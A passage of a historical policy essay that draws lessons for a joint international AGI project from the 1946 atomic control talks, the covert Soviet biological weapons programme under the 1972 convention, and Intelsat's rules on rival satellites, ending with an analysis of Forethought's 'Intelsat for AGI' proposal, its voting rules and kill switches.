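The United States kept making atomic bombs during the talks. It was also secretly trying to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium, which it proposed to put under international control. In July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe link the tests to rivalry between the American armed services, so the tests may not have been a message to Stalin. Still, according to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, Gromyko asked the Commission that month why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful ends. By Goldschmidt's figures, the American stock had grown to about two dozen bombs by mid-1948.

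The American programme was a declared hedge, since Baruch said the United States would keep making bombs until international control was working. The Soviet programme was secret, and it is more doubtful that it was a hedge. Stalin launched a crash effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so he was responding to the American bomb rather than the American plan. A state that builds a bomb as insurance should be willing to stop if the joint project succeeds, and there is little sign that Stalin would have done so.

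The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence analysts and military planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had believed that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and the high-grade uranium to make a bomb quickly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had been more accurate in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

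### Could any version have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan's failure. The two sides disagreed about the order of steps, distrusted each other over Europe and Iran, and had leaders with little interest in a compromise. In their view, better policymaking alone would probably not have saved the plan. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, or if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and been succeeded by someone more accommodating.

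The evidence about Stalin mostly supports them. Holloway shows that he followed the talks closely and edited Soviet proposals, but warns that this does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable alternative was a good way to limit what the Americans gained from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This recollection is late, but it fits the timing of the crash programme.

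Goldschmidt was more hopeful, arguing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their national plants. He thought that if all countries had joined such a treaty at the time, they could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even avoided it. His comparison also suggests that the consultants gave up on inspecting national plants too soon. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, whereas the 1946 talks were about disarming the only country that had any. Goldschmidt's argument also holds only if Stalin would have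 complied with the treaty.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI already has great economic value, while the commercial value of atomic technology was uncertain in 1946. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over a few government plants before a power industry existed. A joint AI project with a similar monopoly would have to take over or close profitable businesses that their home governments would have both commercial and military reasons to protect.

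If Gromyko was right that Stalin wanted a bomb regardless, the Soviet programme did not cause the talks to fail, and a pause in American production would not have changed Stalin's mind. Goldschmidt thought mutual distrust was the main cause. In that case a pause might have helped, because every new American bomb made it look less fair to demand that the Soviet Union open up first. The American programme probably also did some harm by making failure acceptable to many American officials. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many of them valued the bomb as a deterrent and a source of diplomatic influence, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. They therefore had little reason to offer the Soviet Union better terms.

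## The Soviet weapons programme hidden behind the biological weapons ban

The Soviet atomic programme broke no agreement, because the talks of 1946 never produced one, but the biological weapons programme broke a treaty. The Soviet Union signed a ban on such weapons in 1972, and over the next twenty years it ran the largest programme to develop them that historians know of. The programme is the closest historical parallel to a covert hedge, although it ran beside a ban and not a joint project. The treaty's members pooled no money, staff or results that the Soviet Union could divert, whereas members of a joint AI project would.

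### What the convention allowed

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of chemical and biological weapons treaties. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that year. Its draft banned research on them and provided for on-site inspections. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to a US congressional committee, Leitenberg (2014) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

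The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Its first article, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*, bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping disease agents or toxins unless both the kind and the amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans them from having weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

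The article does not specify quantities. A laboratory that develops vaccines needs live cultures and equipment to grow them, and one that studies defences may want to know what an attacker could make. Under the convention, the same laboratory could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owner meant to do, whereas the American consultants of 1946 had wanted a rule that made an unauthorised uranium mine an offence in itself. Munitions and the machines for filling them were much harder to justify as peaceful, but the convention provided no inspectors to look for them. When the Soviet Union ratified it in 1975, the government declared that it had no biological weapons.

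### A weapons agency disguised as an industry

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. A top secret edict that year ordered the creation of Biopreparat, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Biopreparat was nominally a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines, but it answered to a directorate of the General Staff.

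Biopreparat grew to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, says the defence ministry's own biological sites probably employed another 15,000. It puts the cost of Biopreparat's first 15 years at 1.5 billion roubles or more, a large sum for biology but small beside the cost of nuclear weapons. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across all the ministries involved. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 sites under civilian cover and five military ones.

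Biopreparat could pass as legitimate because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. The country also clearly needed better biology, because the government had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. In 1974 the government ordered the use of biotechnology throughout medicine, agriculture and industry. A new institute with expensive equipment therefore had a believable civilian purpose. Some of the civilian work was real. Leitenberg's 2013 slides for CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, put it at 15% and describe a system of cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends.

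| | What the institute was supposed to be doing | Would the convention have allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Open legend** | Civilian research and production | Yes |
| **Closed legend** | Secret research on defence against biological weapons | Yes |
| **Top clearance** | Developing weapons | No |

An outsider who saw through the first cover story would have found a second, which also described legal work. This closed legend explained the secrecy, the guards and the dangerous cultures. An AI agreement that allowed unlimited safety or defensive research could offer similar cover, because testers often have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to measure them.

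Much of the programme was standby production capacity. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to begin mass production within a year of an order, in anticipation of a major war. Most of the time, an inspector at one of these plants might have found only idle or civilian equipment.

The secrecy also had disadvantages for the Soviet Union. As Zilinskas points out, a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Nor can a hidden weapon win concessions from partners, as Japan's hints about a bomb did. Secrecy also protected the programme from questions at home. Leitenberg could not establish what the armed forces meant to do with the weapons, or against whom. The known delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. His slides suggest that the programme may have run out of control, since the officials who set its policy belonged to the organisations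 that ran it and no one else in the government supervised them.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow, began to die of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects grazing animals. The Western press reported the outbreak early in 1980. American officials blamed a leak from a military microbiology laboratory there, while Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. According to CISSM, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were damaging the Biological Weapons Convention and détente.

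The Soviet account was convincing enough that outside experts and the US government disagreed about it. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal. They said all the dead had caught the disease through the gut. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and several colleagues found this plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not collect it until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

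Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994) worked without the official medical records, which the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated. They started with a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of these people, as well as nine survivors or their families. They also read the names on graves and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. After removing doubtful cases, they counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

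They then mapped where patients had probably spent their days in the week of 2 April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, living and dead. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The date came from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it. The classes started on Monday 2 April. Records from the local airport showed a wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, a direction found in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April and drifted south.

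Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *anthrax probe points to military lab*, and it was very strong proof of a leak. But it came more than 15 years after the outbreak, and Meselson and colleagues could not say what the laboratory had been doing. Its officials said they had been working on a better vaccine, which the convention permits. Even if the team had gone to Sverdlovsk in 1979, it could have proved that the government was lying about the meat, but outsiders needed someone who knew the purpose of the work to prove that the government was making weapons.

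### What the defectors revealed

In October 1989 (March, according to Zilinskas), Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. The convention had by then been in force for more than 14 years. Western governments had suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating but had badly underestimated the scale. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames "nuclear blindness", his term for Western officials' inability to see any threat except nuclear weapons. Davis is hardly neutral, since he helped question Pasechnik for British defence intelligence and had tried to interest those officials in the subject. But Leitenberg also thinks American intelligence understood the programme very poorly until the early 1980s.

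The United States and Britain protested in private in the spring of 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991 they raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. According to Leitenberg, Soviet papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, although military officials also lied to him about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which the leadership debated how to keep concealing the programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, helped prepare the first formal reply. When he delivered it to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told Alibekov that he knew none of it was true.

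Alibekov defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, and another scientist from Pasechnik's institute also left that year. Western governments could then check the defectors' accounts against each other. These checks mattered because defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and Leitenberg rejects Alibekov's account of an intercontinental missile armed with biological weapons.

The clearance system helps to explain why it took so long for anyone to come forward, even though so many people worked on the programme. At one institute with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had the top clearance. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. But guesses were of little use to a foreign government, and few people who knew more could leave the country. Schemes that would protect AI whistleblowers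 or let inspectors interview engineers are meant to make discovering a secret programme less dependent on luck.

Soviet leaders began to worry about exposure before Pasechnik left. In November 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling body, discussed destroying the weapons stockpiles because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors, but it planned to keep the rest of the programme. The military and Biopreparat then put off the destruction for several years. The prospect of inspections had some effect, but mainly on plans for the stockpiles, which would have been the hardest evidence to explain, while research could continue under its usual cover.

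### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president after the Soviet collapse, had been party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Under American pressure, he admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention, and in April he ordered it to end. In May a newspaper quoted him saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

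After the admission, Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officers in charge but left them in their jobs. New defectors prompted the United States and Britain to insist on talks in Moscow, and in September 1992 the three governments signed a statement in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites. Western teams visited civilian sites between 1991 and 1994, and what they saw supported the defectors' accounts, but they never got the promised access to the defence ministry's laboratories.

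Davis traces the failure to the first meeting in 1990, when American diplomats conceded that visits should be reciprocal. Russian negotiators later used this to ask for access to American military and commercial facilities, which, in his view, they knew the United States would refuse. They could then say the Americans had something to hide. They also insisted that the three sides first agree on definitions and detailed rules. The talks ended in 1996.

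Davis and Leitenberg both tell this story from the Western side. Russia's demand for reciprocal inspections seemed fair, and no Russian government could easily have accepted inspections that its former enemies were exempt from. But reciprocal inspections work badly when an innocent party has other secrets to protect. A drug company may refuse entry to protect its patents, and its refusal looks much like a weapons laboratory's to outsiders. Members of a joint AI project would have the same difficulty if inspections exposed their companies' model weights and training methods.

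After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again said that all the work had been defensive. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating a protocol to add verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

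A covert programme is insurance only if its owner fears what will happen without it. The former Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed for their joint history of the programme all recalled compulsory KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still making biological weapons. Some had found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them because they had no way to check.

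Soviet officials had some reason to suspect that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. Until 1969 it had run a large one, with hundreds of contracts at universities and companies, so they could argue that the Americans had closed the army's laboratories and moved the work into private ones. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research. The conversion had barely started, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The research that the ban permitted hid a real programme in the Soviet Union and made it hard for the United States to prove that it had ended its own.

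From 1965 the FBI and the US Army made things worse by feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

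Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, calls it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He notes that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about 1971. None of his informants had heard of the American messages, and none of the accounts he collected of the 1971 decision mentions them, which is stronger evidence. But the original papers are still secret, and the timing suggests a possible influence, since the expansion was approved only months after the last false messages.

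Soviet suspicion predated the final phase of the deception. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American programme, which was then real and legal. Garthoff had found only a reference to the decree in an archive index.

Other motives seem to have mattered more in 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men could cite an American threat to win support, whether or not they believed in it. Some leaders may also have seen the American withdrawal as an opportunity. If they expected the United States to keep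 its word and wanted an advantage over it, the programme was cheating rather than a hedge.

Zilinskas infers that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the Americans had stopped, because they had access to raw reports. If he is right, belief in American cheating did more to recruit scientists and silence doubters than to persuade the people at the top. The belief could still have kept the programme going for years. As late as May 1990, a senior party official told Gorbachev in a secret memorandum on the programme that the United States was doing the same. Better evidence of American compliance might have helped sceptics in the Soviet government, but the agencies that would have had to pass it on had strong reasons to withhold it.

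## Intelsat's rule on rival satellites and the AGI proposal modelled on it

Intelsat was an international body that owned and ran communications satellites. From 1973 its members could set up their own satellite systems as long as they first told the other members and discussed the possible harm. By 1986 members had taken six separate systems through this procedure, and Intelsat had found none of them harmful. Forethought's 2026 proposal for a joint AI project is modelled on Intelsat but replaces consultation with something close to an exclusivity rule.

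### Who controlled Intelsat at first

When the United States began sounding out other governments, it was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites, according to the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*. It could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States wanted partners mainly because of the Cold War, since a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries than an American one. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

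Fourteen states, including Vatican City, signed interim agreements in August 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States just over 60%. New members together could hold no more than 17% of the votes, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, held the American share and managed the whole system.

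Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5% between them. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision for 60 days, but the United States could then pass it with the support of the other three.

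The founders disagreed about rival satellites. The United States wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted any member to be free to set up another if its national interest required one. According to Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, the negotiators put off the dispute. The preamble favoured a single system, the question would reopen after five years, and the negotiators agreed orally that members would use only Intelsat's satellites in the meantime. However, the American law that created Comsat reserved the United States' own right to set up additional systems if the national interest required them.

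### What Article XIV(d) required

Talks on permanent agreements opened in February 1969. By then the technical case for a single system had weakened. Planners had thought a global system might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which would have taken a lot of money and coordination. But in 1965 Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, succeeded in a much higher orbit, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. Three such satellites could cover the globe, so a small group of countries could now afford a system.

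The United States still asked members to promise not to set up or use any other satellites for international public services. France led a group that wanted to allow regional systems. These countries feared for their sovereignty in communications and complained that Intelsat placed too few contracts outside the United States. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), firms outside the United States won none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third.

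The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. Article XIV set out a member's obligations to the others if it wanted to use satellites outside the system.

| Kind of separate system | What the member had to do |
|---|---|
| **Domestic public services** | Consult Intelsat's board on technical compatibility |
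| **International public services** | Consult all members on technical compatibility, economic harm and direct links between members |
| **Specialised services** | Consult on technical compatibility |
| **National defence** | Nothing |

Article XIV(d), in the second row, required a member planning a rival satellite system to give the Assembly of Parties all relevant information and consult it. The Assembly, in which each country had one vote, then had six months to decide whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's radio signals, cause it "significant economic harm" or make it harder for members to reach each other directly through Intelsat. The treaty text, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reprints, calls the Assembly's findings recommendations.

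Intelsat and the US government agreed that these recommendations were not legally binding. American officials held that a member could go ahead despite a negative finding if it had met its obligations in good faith. A dispute could end in binding arbitration, and the Assembly could in theory expel a member. Schwartz thought the Assembly was unlikely ever to expel the United States, because that would disrupt the world's communications and badly damage Intelsat.

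The economic test mattered because Intelsat charged every user the same price for the same service. Suppose the system costs $100 million a year to run and carries 100 units of traffic, 80 of them on busy routes, so each unit costs $1 million. If half the busy traffic moves to a rival system and Intelsat's costs stay the same, the remaining 60 units cost about $1.7 million each. The countries that could best afford their own satellites were the heavy users, and if they had left, poorer members would have had to pay higher prices.

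### Symphonie and the American rockets

In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, agreed to merge their national satellite projects into one called Symphonie. They would share the cost equally and place two satellites over the Atlantic to serve Europe, Africa and parts of the Americas. CIA analysts thought the two governments wanted to strengthen Europe's aerospace industry, win more of Intelsat's contracts and avoid a minor role in the global system. Symphonie was itself a small joint project, but it also served the two countries as an openly declared hedge alongside their Intelsat membership.

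Its sponsors at first called it purely experimental and said this made it eligible for American technical help. Within a few months they admitted unofficially that they saw it as the first phase of a working system. They also intended to press for regional systems in Intelsat's permanent charter.

Symphonie was a weak rival to Intelsat. Its estimated cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The French and German governments insisted on dividing contracts equally between their firms, so managers repeatedly had to reassign work. Each satellite would relay two television channels, while Intelsat's fourth generation, due to launch from around the end of 1970, could relay 12. Symphonie may still have helped its owners as a bargaining tool. The non-American share of Intelsat's contracts jumped to at least 28% for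 the fourth generation, which the CIA took as some evidence that the hope of winning more work had been fulfilled.

The two governments also had no working rocket. Symphonie's designers planned to use Europa II, a European launcher still in development, whose predecessor had failed to put anything into orbit. The alternative was an American rocket, which gave the United States far more power over Symphonie than it had through Intelsat's voting rules. Since 1965 a White House directive had barred agencies from giving other countries help that would significantly encourage their communications satellites. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *Memorandum for Mr. Leonard Marks* (1968) described launches as "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. The office did not want to promise a launch even for a domestic Canadian satellite without safeguards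 for Intelsat, because it expected France to ask immediately for the same help with Symphonie.

In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told European governments that the United States would launch their regional satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding, provided they took a substantial part in the American space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. He hoped they would then give up their own rocket. Comsat raised concerns, and in January 1971 Johnson told its president, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that the offer would now depend on a favourable vote by two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly.

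The change could reverse the outcome of a vote. Suppose 75 countries voted and 45 of them, or 60%, supported a European satellite. Under the October offer, the United States would have had to launch it because the Assembly would have made no negative finding. The January version counted the same vote as a negative finding, so the United States would have had no obligation to launch. Johnson saw only the remotest chance that a proposal would win two-thirds if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat. Comsat, the company that managed the joint system, had helped to write these conditions for launching rival satellites. Johnson told its president that he had used wording the company had sent him the day before, with slight revisions.

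A vote that was advisory under the treaty had become nearly binding on any member that needed an American rocket.

### How the launch conditions encouraged Ariane

The United States did launch the two Symphonie satellites from Florida, in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the United States required the satellites' owners to use them for experimental and humanitarian purposes and not commercially. Ministers from ten European countries had already approved a new rocket, later named Ariane, on 31 July 1973.

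ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's manufacturer, attributes the decision to build Ariane to the "draconian non-compete clause" that the United States demanded for Symphonie. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who headed the French and later the European space agency, also counts Ariane among the initiatives that Symphonie helped bring about. Both companies benefit from a story about European independence. The clause cannot be the whole explanation, because European governments had been trying to build a launcher since the early 1960s. But it weakened the best argument against trying again, which Britain had made since 1966, that Europe should rely on American rockets, because the Americans might refuse to launch Europe's commercial satellites.

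Europe built the Ariane rocket partly to escape Intelsat's protectors, but Intelsat became an early customer, and Ariane was soon launching Intelsat's satellites. One of Ariane's promoters recalls in Via Satellite (2026) that an Intelsat order, won in 1977 "with great efforts", made it easier to argue for the company that became Arianespace.

### Did consultation restrain anyone?

The six systems that members took through Article XIV(d) varied widely. The United States won approval in 1974 for satellites serving ships. In 1979, twenty-two countries proposed a European system and the Arab League's members proposed Arabsat. Indonesia and four neighbours had already submitted a network called Palapa-B. In 1980, Algeria got permission to use Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat. The United States and neighbouring countries also arranged to share domestic satellites.

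Intelsat measured harm by asking whether its existing or planned satellites would otherwise have carried the traffic. Regional systems passed this test easily. Distances within Europe and among the Arab states were so short that cables and ground links would have carried most of the calls. For other routes, Intelsat's service was technically awkward or too expensive.

American companies posed a harder problem for Intelsat. By 1984 five of them had applied to run international satellites, mostly across the Atlantic, where Intelsat earned much of its money. They promised large customers more flexible services and cheaper ground equipment. The United States had argued for a single system for twenty years, but it changed its position once its own heavy users wanted something else. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required separate systems, and in July 1985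 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, conditionally authorised them.

The United States let the new companies sell or lease capacity for private networks and television, but barred them from connecting to the public telephone network, which provided Intelsat's basic traffic. According to the FCC's order, which JAXA reprints, the administration wanted this restriction to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat, though it admitted that no such rule could be "air-tight".

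Consultation therefore seems to have shaped some rival systems without stopping any. It forced members to reveal their plans, and the owners of the European system had to consult again in 1980 and 1982 when they wanted to expand it. Some governments may have dropped or trimmed a project before submitting it, which would not show up in a list of approvals. But American control over rockets restrained Symphonie more than any vote did, and it lasted only until Europe had its own rocket.

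Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade despite its rivals. Its members privatised it only in 2001, after fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone business. National programmes harmed Euratom's industrial plans sooner. Intelsat probably fared better because it sold a working service to customers who for years had no comparable alternative.

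### What "Intelsat for AGI" would allow

The philosopher William MacAskill calls his 2026 proposal for Forethought "Intelsat for AGI". According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the United States. The series describes itself as closer to work in progress than to finished research.

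The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the world's chip industry depends on them. France would not be a founder but could join later. The United States would have 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and companies, but companies would get no votes.

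A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds AGI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree to a major decision, and any four could block one.

The draft treaty leaves out this second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5% of the votes, and could take every major decision alone. MacAskill may intend the American vote to stay at 52% whatever companies buy, but the draft doesn't specify this.

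The proposal is also inconsistent about national programmes. In its summary, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project. But the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Smaller runs would need no permission, so Grok 4, which used about half that much compute, would have been allowed.

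In 2026, then, a member could openly keep a fairly strong national programme. It would fall behind if the threshold stayed the same, because Forethought wants the joint project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise have been. But better algorithms would let a member get more from each FLOP, which is one reason the project could change the threshold. The treaty's list of major decisions does not include approval of outside runs, so under the current draft the United States could use its 52% to approve American companies' runs and refuse everyone else's.

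Countries outside the project would have to stay below the same threshold unless given permission, and refrain from attacking members. In return they would get a share of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The financial reward is modest for a large state. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally between countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China's free allocation would be less than 1% of the project's shares. Exclusion from trade would be a much stronger incentive, at least if the members were willing to bear their own losses from enforcing it.

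Members could also buy frontier chips, which are the nearest equivalent to the rockets that Intelsat's members needed. The comparison is not exact, because the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips but depended on no other country for its rockets in the 1960s. Its allies would therefore start with more leverage than France and West Germany had. But a member that lost access to chips after a quarrel might build up its own supply, as Europe did with Ariane.

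### The threat that members would have to give up

MacAskill lists ways other democracies could press the United States to join. They could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, or buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international project. They could also start a rival programme, the "Airbus for AGI". He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most decisions if it joined.

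A rival programme would give the allies leverage before they signed the treaty, but the treaty would then limit how far they could develop that programme. Intelsat's members still had this kind of leverage when they negotiated the permanent agreements, because Symphonie was under construction, and France used the talks to insist on regional systems. The AGI treaty would also be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the allies might have spent years without a frontier programme.

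This timing makes the parallel with Intelsat less reassuring. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait. Forethought concedes that the American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to trade away its later influence. If one country's lead is likely to grow, its partners need protection that still works when the interim agreement ends.

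### Kill switches and divided weights as insurance

MacAskill proposes building that protection into the project by giving the founding countries' leaders kill switches and encrypting the model weights. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the weights, if this proved technically feasible, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

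Bostrom describes a shared switch that several countries could control. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the computers would run only while they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the computers, because any four could keep them running. With a minimum of nine, any one country could stop them.

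MacAskill does not say how many leaders would have to act together to stop the project. If one country can stop it, New Zealand can paralyse it, and so can a thief who steals New Zealand's key and blocks its messages. If it takes six countries, the United States needs only three loyal partners to carry on.

Even a perfect switch would protect a member against only some of the dangers that lead governments to hedge.

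| What a member fears | Kill switches and divided weights | A national programme |
|---|---|---|
| **The strongest member seizes the project** | Could stop the seized computers and keep stored models locked | Gives the member models of its own |
| **Another member breaks out at a secret site** | Little help, because the site has no switch | Gives the member something to respond with |
| **The joint project fails** | No help | Keeps staff and computers at work |
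| **The project forbids military use** | No help | Can supply the armed forces |

If Britain used a switch to stop the project's computers in a crisis, both Britain and the United States would lose access to AGI. A national programme, by contrast, gives its owner something to use.

Protection against seizure would depend on who had physical control of the data centres. The American government could send engineers into those on its soil to disable the switches or replace the parts that check for messages. Encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer has to unlock them to run the model, so the machines would have to keep the host government from reading them while the model ran. The project also could not divide its know-how, so an American contractor's staff could train a new model even if nobody could unlock the old one.

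The data centres outside the United States offer a cruder kind of insurance, because their hosts could seize them in turn, as the 1946 plan intended for atomic plants. But if the other eight founders split their share equally, each would hold only about 6% of the project's computing power, while the United States would hold 50%. All eight would have to act together quickly to match it, in a crisis that the United States had started.

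Governments would probably trust these devices only if their own engineers could inspect and test them. A test that stopped the machines would be expensive but far more convincing than a signed agreement. The United States would also have to accept the devices. Its president would be giving foreign leaders the power to shut down the country's most valuable computers, and more reliable devices would be harder to get through Congress.

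A cautious ally would probably accept the switches and still keep some chips and engineers at home. It might settle for spare capacity instead of a running programme, because the switches could give it more time after an attempted seizure. They would matter much less to a member that mainly feared the project's incompetence or wanted weapons.

### Leaving national projects alone

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a staged plan that would merge other projects into the joint one only at a late stage. Governments could then keep their insurance until they had seen the joint project work. The plan's weakness is that the national projects would keep growing in the meantime, with their own staff, customers and political supporters. Euratom's members would not merge even the civil programmes they already had. Governments would therefore need a stronger reason to join later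 than they had at the start, such as a joint project so far ahead that competing with it looked pointless.

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals around the world would buy shares in them. States would not have to pool anything. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell, and the company would place some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

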